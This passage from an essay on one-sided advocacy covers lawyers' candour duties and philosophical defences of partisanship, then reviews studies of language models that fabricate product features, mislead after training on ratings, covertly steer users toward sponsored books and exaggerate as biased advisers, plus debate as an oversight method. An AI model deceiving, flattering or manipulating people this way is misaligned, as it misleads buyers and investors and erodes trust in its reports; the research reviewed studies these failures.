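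A lawyer must also cite any directly adverse authority she knows of in the controlling jurisdiction if the other side hasn't cited it. A brief in an Ohio contract case would have to mention an Ohio Supreme Court ruling squarely against the client, but could leave out a similar ruling from Oregon.

A lawyer has no general duty to volunteer adverse facts. One reason for treating law and facts differently is that a judge who overlooks a precedent may get the law wrong for people outside the case, while a mistake about the facts mostly affects the two parties. The parties can also use discovery to demand documents and testimony from each other.

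A lawyer's duty not to offer false evidence applies when she knows the evidence is false, not when she only suspects it. Under the comments, she should resolve doubts in her client's favour, but she can't ignore an obvious falsehood. If she learns that evidence she has already offered is false, she must first urge her client to correct it. If that fails and withdrawing from the case wouldn't undo the damage, she must tell the court, even if the information is confidential. Otherwise, according to the comments, a client could force the lawyer to take part in a fraud on the court by insisting on silence.

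Rule 8.4(c) is broader and forbids any conduct involving "dishonesty, fraud, deceit or misrepresentation". It doesn't mention courts or false statements, so a lawyer can break it using only true sentences. Read literally, it might also forbid bluffing in negotiations, which other rules allow, so lawyers generally interpret it alongside the more specific rules.

### What she owes her opponent

Under Rule 4.1(a), a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to an opposing party or anyone outside the case. But she generally needn't inform an opponent of relevant facts, as a University of Texas School of Law training paper emphasises. An article from the State Bar of Arizona concludes that the ethics rules protect courts from misleading silence far better than they protect opposing parties. In its example, a lawyer negotiating for an injured client clearly may not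 lie about the cost of future medical care. But the article found it unclear whether she must tell the other side's lawyer about a new prognosis showing that the client won't need the care, if that lawyer plainly doesn't know about it.

In *Spaulding v. Zimmerman*, a 1962 case in Minnesota, defence lawyers kept silent about a life-threatening condition. A doctor working for the defence examined David Spaulding, a young man hurt in a car crash, and found an aneurysm that Spaulding's own doctors had missed. The lawyers settled for $6,500 without disclosing it. Spaulding learned of the aneurysm about two years later, at a medical examination for the army reserve.

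The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that a judge could set the settlement aside, but it didn't hold that the lawyers should have told Spaulding during the negotiations. Its reason was that he had been a minor, so the settlement had needed a judge's approval. By the time the lawyers asked for that approval, the two sides were no longer opponents, and the judge had only the lawyers to rely on. The Model Rules now permit a lawyer to reveal a confidence to prevent a reasonably certain death, but they still don't require it.

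Under the rules, lawyers have the most freedom to bluff about price. Under a comment to Rule 4.1, which PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"* discusses, estimates of value and statements about what settlement a party would accept ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. A lawyer can therefore write "My client won't accept less than $300,000" when her client would take $200,000. Todd, writing for the District of Columbia Bar, says that the rule "permits a degree of guile". As with puffery, the justification is that negotiators expect such claims and discount them. This is less convincing when the other party is negotiating for the first time and has no lawyer.

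Rule 4.1(b) requires a lawyer to disclose a material fact when silence would assist a client's crime or fraud, unless the confidentiality rule forbids disclosure. The confidentiality rule has an exception for frauds that would cause someone substantial harm, so in those cases Rule 4.1(b) makes disclosure compulsory.

*Client insists on lying in loan application?* (Hudson, 2026) describes an example from the ABA's Formal Opinion 526, published on 18 November 2026. A borrower asks his lawyer to give a lender an evaluation of his collateral. The lawyer does so in good faith, then discovers that the collateral doesn't exist. She should first try to persuade the client to tell the lender the truth. If he refuses, she must usually make a "noisy withdrawal", which means ceasing to represent him and telling the lender that she no longer stands by her evaluation. The rule requires her to disclose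 only enough to avoid assisting the fraud.

### When nobody is there to answer

In an emergency, a judge may hear only one side, in an ex parte proceeding. For example, a company might seek a temporary restraining order this way because it fears the other party would destroy something if it knew about the request.

In an ex parte proceeding, Rule 3.3(d) requires the lawyer to tell the judge all the material facts she knows that the judge needs for an informed decision, "whether or not the facts are adverse". *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* explains that the judge depends entirely on her for those facts. The official comment gives the same reason. A lawyer can ordinarily present one side because she expects an opponent to present the other, but here no opponent does so.

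A lawyer can usually stay silent about facts that hurt her client, but she must disclose them to the judge when the opposing side is absent. This is the most useful rule for anyone judging a persuasive document outside court.

### Briefs drafted with AI

The ABA applied its rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, and made no exception for text that a lawyer didn't write. Before filing a machine-drafted document, a lawyer has to check it for false statements of fact and law, omitted controlling authority and misleading arguments. Invented cases have received most of the publicity since 2023, when a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief citing rulings that ChatGPT had made up. Omitted precedents are harder to catch because nothing in the brief looks wrong.

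State bars have mostly taken the same approach. The Alabama State Bar's *Artificial intelligence use best practices under existing professional conduct rules* says that AI creates no new ethical duties and that lawyers remain fully responsible for their work. The opinion also covers agents, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include a separate guideline on verifying AI-assisted work. The association's House of Delegates approved them on 31 October. A New York City Bar committee wants a national framework within the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*.

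Florida may set a stricter limit. On 3 December, *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) described a proposed opinion under which lawyers should never use AI agents to take depositions, negotiate claims or do other work that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. The limit makes sense for negotiation, where the rules permit some bluffs and forbid others, and an agent would have to tell them apart while the other side waited for an answer.

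### The argument for partisanship

The best-known defence of one-sided lawyers comes from a 1958 report by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller and the lawyer John Randall, who later became president of the ABA. Their argument about truth has roughly four premises:

1. A person who investigates a dispute alone tends to settle on a familiar explanation too early. Hearing a strong case for each side keeps the question open for longer.
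2. Somebody committed to one side will build a stronger case for it than a neutral investigator would.
3. Each side has the means and the motive to expose what the other gets wrong or leaves out.
4. An impartial judge decides, under rules that stop either side from corrupting the evidence.

If all four hold, a lawyer who argues only one side helps the judge reach the right answer, even though the lawyer isn't looking for it.

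Fuller and Randall thought partisanship had limits. They wrote that an advocate plays the role badly when the desire to win leads her to "muddy the headwaters of decision". They also argued that the reasons for partisanship at trial do not justify a lawyer's helping with unfair conduct when advising clients outside court.

Monroe Freedman, a law professor, defended partisan advocacy more by appeal to rights than to truth. He argued that a person facing the power of the state is entitled to have someone put his case, and that few people can do that well for themselves. A client will tell his lawyer what she needs to know only if he trusts her to stay on his side, so she must remain partisan even when that makes a true verdict less likely. In 1966 Freedman concluded that a defence lawyer could properly cross-examine a truthful witness to make the witness look like a liar, and could put a client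 on the stand knowing that he would commit perjury. Such cross-examination is still common in criminal defence. Rule 3.3 prohibits knowingly presenting perjury, although some states have required lawyers to let a defendant testify anyway.

### The critics and their opponents

David Luban, in *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), argued that nobody has shown that adversarial trials find the truth better than alternatives such as Germany's civil courts, where judges do much of the questioning that American lawyers do. Luban accepted Freedman's argument for criminal defence, where the state is strong and the defendant usually weak. But he thought the best case for the adversary system in a civil dispute between two companies is that it works about as well as the alternatives and would be expensive to replace.

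Luban's most important claim is that an institution only slightly better than its rivals can justify small departures from ordinary morality by the people who work in it, but not serious harm. For example, the inconvenience of redesigning civil procedure doesn't excuse a lawyer who stays silent about an aneurysm.

In *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999), Arthur Applbaum argued that an act can be both advocacy and deception. He was answering the claim, sometimes made by lawyers, that they don't deceive because what they do is called advocacy. A lawyer who uses a true sentence to make a jury believe something false has done both. Applbaum argued that the rules of her profession can't settle whether this is justified, because the person on the receiving end may never have agreed to them. His best-known illustration was Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served the monarchy and then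 the governments of the Revolution, and could always describe his work as the duty of his office.

Daniel Markovits conceded in *A Modern Legal Ethics* (2008) that even lawyers who keep every rule lie and cheat by ordinary standards. He defended their role on the grounds that a society whose members disagree deeply needs losers to accept court decisions, and people are more willing to do so if a loyal advocate has put their case as they would have put it themselves. Whatever its merits in court, this argument does little to justify a one-sided pitch deck, since the founder's having a loyal writer is unlikely to make an investor feel better about losing her money.

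Tim Dare defended partisan lawyering only in the form of "mere-zeal", which means pursuing the client's legal rights with full energy. He argued that the lawyer's role does not include "hyper-zeal", the pursuit of any advantage the law can be made to yield. Bradley Wendel's *Lawyers and Fidelity to Law* (2010) takes a similar position, arguing that lawyers owe clients what the law entitles them to, even if the clients want more. Wendel allows more aggressive interpretations of the law in litigation than in private advice, because an opponent and a judge can correct them.

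Dare and Wendel are more convincing than their critics on ordinary civil cases, since they explain why a lawyer may argue one side without having to defend every trick. But their answer to the critics depends on the law fixing what the client is entitled to. Nobody is legally entitled to an investment or to a newspaper reader's agreement, so outside court a writer can't justify one-sidedness as only securing what the sender is owed.

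### Experiments with and without an opponent

Researchers have tested the factual part of the claim that opposition brings out the truth. In 1972 John Thibaut, Laurens Walker and Allan Lind found that people who had been led to expect one verdict relied less on that expectation when two advocates presented the evidence, much as Fuller and Randall predicted. But the next year the same group found that law students acting for one side searched harder for evidence when their early evidence was poor. The evidence they then presented made the weaker side look stronger than it was.

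AI researchers revived the question to find out whether people can supervise systems that know more than they do. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to a question about a story. The judges couldn't read the story but could see quotations that software had checked against it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Weaker models acting as judges reached 76%, compared with 48%.

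Those comparisons show that debate beat no advice, which isn't enough to justify the adversary system. A fairer test compares debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer, right or wrong. Julian Michael and colleagues ran such a test in 2023 with human debaters, and judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing one adviser. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used language models as both advisers and judges, and found that debate also beat a single adviser across several kinds of task. Debate's advantage over letting the judge answer alone was less reliable, and was clearest when the debaters had read something the judge hadn't.

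*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when an advocate has no opponent. In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Each then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to make things up. The students knew only that it might not always be correct. After each conversation, they learned the right answer.

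On the fifth question, the model always disagreed with the student. It persuaded the student 82% of the time when arguing for a false answer and 76% when arguing for a true one, a difference that could be due to chance. The students' accuracy on that question was 51% before the conversation and 47% after. Even a model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of them.

The researchers had made persuasion easy by choosing a fifth question on which each student had little confidence. They estimated that about 40% would have switched answers by chance. Across all four experiments, the truth had an advantage when people were already confident of their answer. The first experiment had no group that heard from both sides, so it can't show that an opponent would have helped. But it undermines a common excuse for one-sided writing, that false claims are harder to argue for and readers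 will notice when an argument is strained. When participants in another experiment got no feedback, a consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time and a consistently right one 38%.

A contest can be unfair even when both sides have an advocate. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeal cases from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. The judges in each case had disagreed, so competent lawyers could reasonably argue either side. Four language models wrote 1,200 arguments for the parties. Then 20 models or model settings acted as judges. For each decision, they read the facts and one argument from each side, each written by a different model.

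Because the experiment assigned advocates to sides at random, each would win about half its cases if the quality of the advocacy made no difference. Suttle and Lillis scored a judge by how far the results departed from an even split. If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of n contests, the score is |m₁ − m₂| / 2n. A result of 75 wins to 25 gives 50/200, or 0.25, the difference between the better advocate's 75% and 50%.

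Every judge had a score significantly above zero. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won about two-thirds of the time before Gemini 3 Pro with a large thinking budget and about 90% of the time before the DeepSeek chat model. In half the tests, the advocates had read a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. For most judges, this changed the gap little, though it should have helped weak advocates catch up if they lost mainly because they missed good points. This suggests presentation mattered as well as substance.

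A low score isn't always good. Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge that decided at random, or always favoured the first argument, would also seem hard to persuade. The cases had no agreed right answers, so the results don't show how often the better advocate led a judge to the wrong decision. But they do show that having two sides isn't enough if one argues much better than the other. A company that uses an excellent AI drafter to sue a customer who writes his own reply may gain an advantage that has nothing to do with the merits of its case.

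### Persuasion without a court

The table compares a brief with other persuasion documents.

| Document | Who answers it? | Who decides? | What binds the writer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief in an ordinary lawsuit | The other side, which can demand documents | An impartial judge | Professional rules and court sanctions |
| Emergency request without notice | Nobody, until a later hearing | An impartial judge | The same, plus the duty to disclose adverse facts |
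| Pitch deck | Nobody | An investor risking her own or her fund's money | Fraud law |
| Op-ed | Perhaps another writer, later and for other readers | Each reader alone | The editor's standards and libel law |
| Grant application | Nobody | Reviewers, who are usually expert | The funder's terms and fraud law |
| Cover letter | Nobody, though a referee may contradict it | An employer | Very little, unless the applicant lies |

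Grant applicants compete for the same money, so they have a motive to persuade, but unlike opponents in an adversarial process, they can't correct one another. If forty laboratories apply, each praises its own project and none has seen the others' data, so nobody tells the reviewers what a particular applicant left out. The same is true of start-ups competing for an investor and of candidates for a job.

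Op-eds come closer to a debate, because writers answer each other and a reader who follows an issue for months will probably see both sides. Someone who reads only one article gets one side, whereas a judge hears both. The strongest form of Fuller and Randall's argument therefore applies better to public debate as a whole than to any single contribution.

The main feature of an ex parte hearing is that the judge depends on one party for the facts, and readers of these documents are in the same position. But a judge's order binds someone who isn't there, with the power of the state behind it, while an investor risks money she controls and can ask questions or walk away. That is a good reason not to copy Rule 3.3(d) exactly. Nobody expects an applicant to list his weaknesses in a cover letter, and an employer can ask about them at the interview.

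In another respect, the judge is better protected than the investor. In a federal court, a restraining order made without notice normally expires within 14 days, and the absent party can then give its side. An investor who has wired the money can't count on being able to reverse the decision after hearing the other side.

A reasonable standard for a document with no opponent is that the sender discloses any adverse fact she knows if the reader is unlikely to discover it and it would probably change the decision. An applicant for a driving job should mention that he lost his licence last week. A laboratory that describes a promising pilot study should mention that it tried and failed to repeat the result. The founder of the dental-scheduling company should mention her largest customer's notice. None of them has to argue the other side, and they can still choose their best evidence and present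 it well.

### The brief against the departing customer

Suppose the contract with the departing customer, a chain of clinics, has a year left at $30,000 a month. The company sues for the remaining $360,000. Under the contract, the customer can leave early if the software is down for more than two hours of clinic time in each of two consecutive months, not counting planned maintenance. The software was down for five hours in April, all on one day, and for three hours in May.

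The company argues that the April hours count as planned maintenance because it emailed every clinic at seven that morning to announce them. Its lawyer asks an assistant to draft a brief that presents only the company's side.

The brief needn't mention that two other customers have complained about outages, or that the founder privately thinks the chain was right to be angry. It can quote the maintenance clause first and devote one sentence to the May outage. It can also ignore a ruling from another state that favours the customer, since that ruling doesn't bind this court.

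A one-sided brief can't leave out an adverse ruling from the state's own supreme court. Suppose that court once decided that maintenance announced on the same day was not "planned". If the customer's lawyer has missed the case, the company's lawyer must still cite it. She can then try to distinguish it, perhaps because the earlier contract required 48 hours' warning and this one doesn't define the word. If the assistant finds the case but leaves it out without telling her because it hurts the company's position, she may file an incomplete brief without realizing it. She breaks Rule 3.3 only if she knows of the ruling, but checking for it is part of her job.

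The lawyer can also argue a point she expects to lose. The contract requires the customer to send notice by registered post, but the customer sent an email. She thinks the judge will excuse this because the company plainly received the message. Her argument has some basis in the contract, so it isn't frivolous, and her doubts don't make it dishonest.

Now suppose the company's files contain a message that an engineer sent on the morning of the outage: "Database crashed overnight. Tell the clinics it's maintenance." Once the lawyer has read it, she can't write that the company took the system down for planned maintenance, or file a statement from the head of engineering that says so.

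A careful drafter might try a subtler sentence, such as "At 7 a.m., the company notified every clinic of maintenance." This is literally true, because the company did send that email, but a judge would conclude that maintenance took place. Under the comments to Rule 3.3, failing to disclose something can be equivalent to an affirmative misrepresentation, and this would be a clear example. A lawyer who had already filed the sentence in good faith would have to correct it.

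She doesn't have to attach the engineer's message to her brief. But if the customer asks in discovery for documents about the outages, the company must hand over the message, and hiding or deleting it would be a separate wrong.

The question is harder if the customer never asks. The lawyer might then write, "The customer has not proved that the April outage was unplanned." Judges understand this as a claim about the evidence before the court, and the rules probably allow it. Applbaum would still call it deception if she used it to make the judge think the outage was planned. Dare and Wendel would ask what the company is entitled to. If the customer had a right to leave, the company has no right to the $360,000 on this ground, and winning because its opponent forgot to request a document looks like hyper-zeal. A scrupulous lawyer could drop the maintenance argument and rely on the missing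 registered letter.

In a settlement letter, she could say the company won't take less than $300,000 when it would accept $200,000. But she couldn't write that no other customer has reported an outage when two have, because that is a false statement of fact and might well affect how much the customer offers.

The company might also ask a judge, without telling the customer, for an emergency order to stop the customer from giving a rival access to the software. The lawyer would then have to tell the judge about the crash, the engineer's message and the emailed notice, because they all bear on whether the customer is entitled to leave. If the judge denies the request because of those facts, the company can still notify the customer and argue its own side at an ordinary hearing.

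## What language models do when asked to persuade

A drafter can make the scheduling company's documents misleading through fabrication, such as inventing the claim "Clinically proven to save 10 hours a week"; through selective emphasis, which means including only the true facts that flatter the company; or through vagueness, such as "may help many clinics save time", which is too loose to be wrong. A test that looks only for false statements would pass a deck that shows the growth chart and omits the letter, so it matters which of these a study measured.

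In most studies, researchers put models in simulated shops and tell them to sell. Rates of dishonesty vary greatly between studies, largely because the instructions differ.

### Inventing features to win a sale

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest rates of fabrication. Four language models acted as competing online merchants in marketplaces built from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Each model saw its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true attributes, then wrote its own listing. Any attribute it added that did not appear in the product's full record counted as a fabrication.

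The researchers told the models to "only include an attribute if your product GENUINELY has it". Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the attributes the models added to the listing were still fabrications.

The prompts applied heavy pressure. In one version, the model's only objective was to beat its competitors on attractiveness. In another, the model was told that omitting anything a top rival listed would lose the sale, and that it should "Ignore generic disclaimers", which could reasonably be read as cancelling the instruction to be honest. Few marketing managers write prompts like these, though "make us sound at least as good as the market leader" is similar.

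Rewording the honesty instruction helped only a little. Yang and colleagues tried six versions, including a polite request, an ethical appeal and a checklist. With the prompt to win at all costs, fabrication rates ranged from 43% to 93%, compared with 82% to 99% without an honesty instruction. The most effective version was a warning that false attributes would bring complaints and damage the merchant's reputation. It cut fabrication to 43% in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 48% in GPT-4.1 mini, but only to 72% in Llama 3.3 and 81% in Gemma 3.

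Models rarely invented anything when their product differed from everyone else's, but they invented far more when several merchants sold similar products. Scheduling products are similar in this way, since most offer a calendar, reminders and online booking.

Inventing features also made listings more persuasive. Yang and colleagues had other models act as buyers and showed them two listings for the same product, one of which included a single false feature. Gemma 3 chose the listing with the false feature 80% of the time, and GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it at least 95% of the time. The models had no way to check the claims, so this choice was not unreasonable.

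### Making false claims expensive

A marketplace usually can't check whether a jacket is waterproof, but it does receive complaints. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty that uses nothing else. Every merchant has a reputation *r* between 0 and 1, which buyers see as a star rating, and merchants with lower ratings sell less. Reputation recovers slowly by itself. After each round, the marketplace subtracts a penalty *P* that depends on the merchant's complaint rate *D*:

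P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

Here *c* sets the overall severity and τ is the complaint rate that the marketplace forgives. Some satisfied customers complain by mistake, so a penalty on every complaint would punish honest merchants. The marketplace estimates the rate of mistaken complaints from the merchants with the fewest complaints, and sets τ somewhat higher. In the simulation, about 5% of satisfied buyers complained and τ was 7.5%, so an honest merchant normally lost nothing.

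The term with λ increases the penalty for merchants with good reputations. Buyers scrutinise trusted merchants less, so a trusted merchant gets fewer complaints for the same lie, and a flat penalty would punish that merchant too lightly. Yang and colleagues set λ at about 3.6. If two merchants both have a complaint rate of 17.5%, ten points above the forgiven level, the one with no reputation loses 0.1*c* and the one with a perfect reputation loses 0.46*c*. The value of λ depends on an assumption about how fast scrutiny declines, which nobody has measured.

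Honest merchants kept all their sales under this rule. The other penalties the researchers tried reduced their sales by 4% to 11%. Merchants that kept lying sold less as their ratings fell, which gave buyers some protection regardless of what the listings contained.

But the penalty alone barely changed what the models wrote. Fabrication fell only when the researchers also told the merchant, in a note after each drop in reputation, that whatever it had changed in its last listing was hurting it and that it should "reverse that specific change this round." A control note that came at the same points but didn't mention sales or reputation had almost no effect. When the corrective note stayed in the prompt for the rest of the run, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points in the two models that had fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points in the others.

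Yang and colleagues call this self-interested honesty, because the note didn't mention lying and the models fabricated freely when doing so did them no harm. I think that overstates the result, since the note specified what the merchant should undo, and the models may have been following an instruction. The experiment does show that they rarely connected a fall in sales with their own invented claims until something directed them to look.

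The penalty suits a shop with many repeat sales, where buyers soon find out that the jacket leaks. It would do little to protect the investor in the scheduling company, who buys once and may not learn about the letter until after wiring the money. It is also weaker against selective emphasis, because customers rarely complain about facts they never discover.

### Training a model on what buyers choose

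Training is another source of pressure, besides prompts. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examined whether training a model to sell also teaches it to mislead. It used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote pairs of sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, with instructions to stay true to the product description.

GPT-4o mini then simulated twenty buyers, using short biographies that included one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, and each buyer chose between the pitches. El and Zou trained the model on the winning pitches, and in a second method they also trained it to predict the buyers' comments. Finally, GPT-4o graded pitches for 1,024 new products and flagged any that would probably count as an unfair or deceptive practice.

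| Model and training | Wins against its untrained version | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Llama, pitches and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% | +57.1% |
| Qwen, pitches and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |

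El and Zou's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures are for Llama models trained with different methods. The model with the sales increase had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation.

The absolute changes are small. Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60% means about three more misleading pitches per thousand. That increase may not be real, because El and Zou ran the grader three times, and in two runs the rate was 2.54% both before and after training. Qwen's relative increase is much larger, but its rate started below 1%, and its sales barely rose.

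Better evidence comes from a second experiment, in which the simulated buyers had only demographic details such as age, sex and income instead of a biography. Training on pitches and comments raised Llama's misrepresentation rate from 2.44% to 3.58%, and every run after training had a higher rate than every run before it. Qwen's rate hardly changed.

The grader's flags also mix different faults. For a watch case, the pitch from the untrained Llama or Qwen model made no claim about the material. One trained version praised its "high-quality materials", which is vague enough to pass as puffery. Another described "soft and flexible silicone", which is a fabrication because the product description didn't mention silicone. El and Zou compared the grader with human labels on just 20 sales pitches, and it matched the labels on 18.

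Results outside sales were mixed. For social media posts, the grader flagged any number that wasn't in the source article. Qwen's rate rose from 1.66% to as much as 4.79%, while Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. In election messages, both models invented more numbers after training.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The 38 participants each judged about two dozen pairs, so the answers weren't independent and the result is less certain than El and Zou's significance test implies. The result also doesn't show that deception caused the preference. Training added three misleading pitches per thousand, so even if each one had turned a loss into a win, they would account for only 0.3 points of a gain of about six. Unless the grader missed many misleading pitches, the model mostly learned to write pitches that people liked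 better.

Training on ratings had a far larger effect in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The study compared two older Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that evaluators rate highly. The models advised shoppers who wanted a particular feature, such as 5G. They could see a product table in which the cheapest item had the feature, lacked it or had a blank entry for it.

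Before this training, Llama-3-8b told shoppers that the item had the feature in 20.9% of cases where the table was blank, and in 11.8% of cases where the table showed that the item lacked it. After the training, these rates rose to 84.5% and 67.9%. Evaluators were also much happier with its answers.

The model didn't seem to have become confused about the products. Liang and colleagues used multiple-choice questions to estimate the probability it assigned to each claim, then measured how closely its statements followed those estimates. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between the two. The index is near 0 if the model consistently asserts what it believes or consistently asserts the opposite. It is near 1 if the model's assertions don't depend on its beliefs, as in Frankfurt's account of bullshit. Training raised the index by about 0.29.

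This supports DeVilling's argument that training on ratings rewards a model for seeming reliable, at least for small models from 2023 and 2024. The effect here is probably larger than El and Zou's because the shopper hopes to hear a particular answer, and evaluators reward the assistant for giving it before anyone has seen the product. A marketing manager who rates a draft before any clinic has tried the software is in much the same position as those evaluators.

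### Praise for one product, doubts about the rest

When stronger models can choose their own tactics, they seem to lie less and rely more on selecting what to tell people. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two experiments in which 2,012 people each picked an e-book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some used an ordinary search page, and others talked to an assistant running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 235b or GPT-5.2. The software randomly designated one book in five as sponsored, and participants generally didn't know this.

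Among people who used a search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% chose a sponsored book. The share was 26.8% with an AI assistant that also listed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the assistant to persuade people to choose sponsored books, 61.2% did. All five models were about equally persuasive.

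Salvi and colleagues then coded the tactics the assistants used. The table gives the percentage-point difference between how often each tactic appeared in descriptions of sponsored books and in descriptions of other books.

| Tactic | Kind | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional language | Selective praise | +96 |
| Linking the book to the reader's tastes | Selective emphasis | +65 |
| Plausible claims about a book's reception, with no support in the catalogue | Possible fabrication | +43 |
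| Citing popularity as a reason to read it | Selective emphasis | +33 |
| Positive claims that the catalogue contradicts | Fabrication | +3 |
| Caveats and warnings | Selective emphasis | −55 |
| A flat, minimal description | Selective emphasis | −42 |

Outright fabrication was rare, but how rare depends on what counts as fabrication. Suppose an assistant writes that critics adored a novel when the catalogue contains no reviews. Salvi and colleagues call this embellishment. Under advertising law, the claim would be unsubstantiated, and if the model had no basis for it, it is a fabrication. Some of these claims may have been true, since the catalogue consisted of well-known books that probably appeared in the models' training data.

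The selective praise was also dishonest because it depended on a random label. The software chose the sponsored books at random, so the same novel could get superlatives in one conversation and a warning in the next. An assistant that praises books on this basis is much like Learned Hand's insincere seller.

Making the alternatives sound worse may have influenced choices more than praising the sponsored books. People were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant hedged more about the other books or described them more flatly. The researchers didn't control how much the assistant hedged, so this is only a correlation. Superlatives showed no such link, but nearly every sponsored book received them, so there was little variation to study.

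The prompt for the main experiment told the assistants that participants had consented to being deceived, which might have made them less scrupulous than usual. But in another version, the prompt contained no such statement, the screen clearly marked sponsored books, and participants knew from the start that the assistant would promote some products. The assistants used nearly the same tactics, and 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% in the main experiment, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

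Most of these readers took the sponsored book even though they knew about the one-sidedness, which is some evidence against the view that such knowledge makes it harmless. But the stakes were low, since participants weren't spending their own money and any of the highly rated books might have suited them. When offered a dollar instead, roughly the same share of each group kept the book, between 30% and 39%. Among those whom an assistant had tried to persuade, that share fell by about five points after the researchers explained what had happened.

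In a third version, the assistants had instructions to be subtle. The share of people choosing sponsored books fell to 40.7%, but people were worse at spotting the promotion. They averaged 9.5% on a measure of how accurately they could name the promoted books, compared with 17.9% in the main experiment.

Misleading truths, or paltering, can also do more damage than unsupported claims. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value shoppers got from their purchases. Before training on human feedback, paltering and unverified claims did about equal harm, at −0.49 and −0.58 on the researchers' scale. After training, paltering did more harm, at −0.89, while unverified claims did about as much as before, at −0.53. This gives some support to Schauer and Zeckhauser's guess that paltering might cause more total harm than lying.

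These labels are not very reliable, however. A language model applied them, and when people labelled the same kind of text, their agreement was only 0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model matched the majority of human labellers 70% to 90% of the time.

### Vagueness and predictable exaggeration

Liang and colleagues also tracked two kinds of vagueness, weasel words (such as "studies suggest") and empty rhetoric. Training on human feedback increased both, but neither measurably harmed shoppers afterwards. Perhaps shoppers ignored the vague language, which would fit the courts' view that buyers don't rely on puffery. But a shopper who wants to know whether a phone has 5G can spot a non-answer more easily than most buyers can.

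Models used more of every kind of misleading language when they had to serve both a user and a company with its own interests. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, weasel words increased by 13.9% and unverified claims by 26.7%. A drafter working for a sender faces a similar conflict, though these models were giving advice rather than writing copy.

Economists have a theory of when an adviser in that position should be vague. In a model that Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982, an adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message to a reader, who then chooses an action. The reader wants the action to match the number. The adviser wants it to be higher by some amount *b*, the bias. A reader who knows about the bias won't take a precise claim at face value, so in equilibrium the adviser can credibly report only a range. The largest possible number of ranges is

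N = ⌈−½ + ½√(1 + 2/b)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With a bias of 0.01 the adviser can distinguish seven ranges. With 0.12 it can distinguish only two, below 0.26 and above it.

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models the adviser's role and collected 39,569 responses. The models typically reported a specific number, which was the true value plus their bias. With a true value of 0.60 and a bias of 0.12, a model would report about 0.72. Telling the models that honesty was important, or that they should maximise their own payoff, made almost no difference.

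The researchers describe this as revealing too much, because a reader who knows the pattern can subtract 0.12 and recover the true number. It still isn't quite honest, because the message is false if it is meant as a report of that number. Most of the messages were bare numbers, though, so some models may have meant them as advice about what to do, in which case 0.72 is what the adviser wants.

Readers need experience to correct for the exaggeration. The simulated reader in the benchmark learned from hundreds of messages, but an investor who has seen only one pitch deck from a founder doesn't have that experience.

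The newer models could be vague when the researchers suggested it. When told how many ranges to use, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct range in 84% to 99% of messages, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. The four older models almost never did.

The models had no reason to be vague unprompted, because vagueness would have increased the adviser's loss, which was the squared distance between the reader's action and the one the adviser wanted. With a bias of 0.12, the loss was 0.12², or about 0.014, if the reader subtracted the exaggeration. Using the two ranges would have raised the average loss to about 0.050. Hasani Balyani and colleagues point out that the results therefore can't be used to predict what models would do when vagueness is to their advantage. A product page may be such a case, since a company that writes "saves staff time" doesn't have to prove a number.

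### More persuasive and less accurate

Specific claims probably persuade better than vague copy, though vague copy may be safer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of persuasion by language models. Its three experiments tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made.

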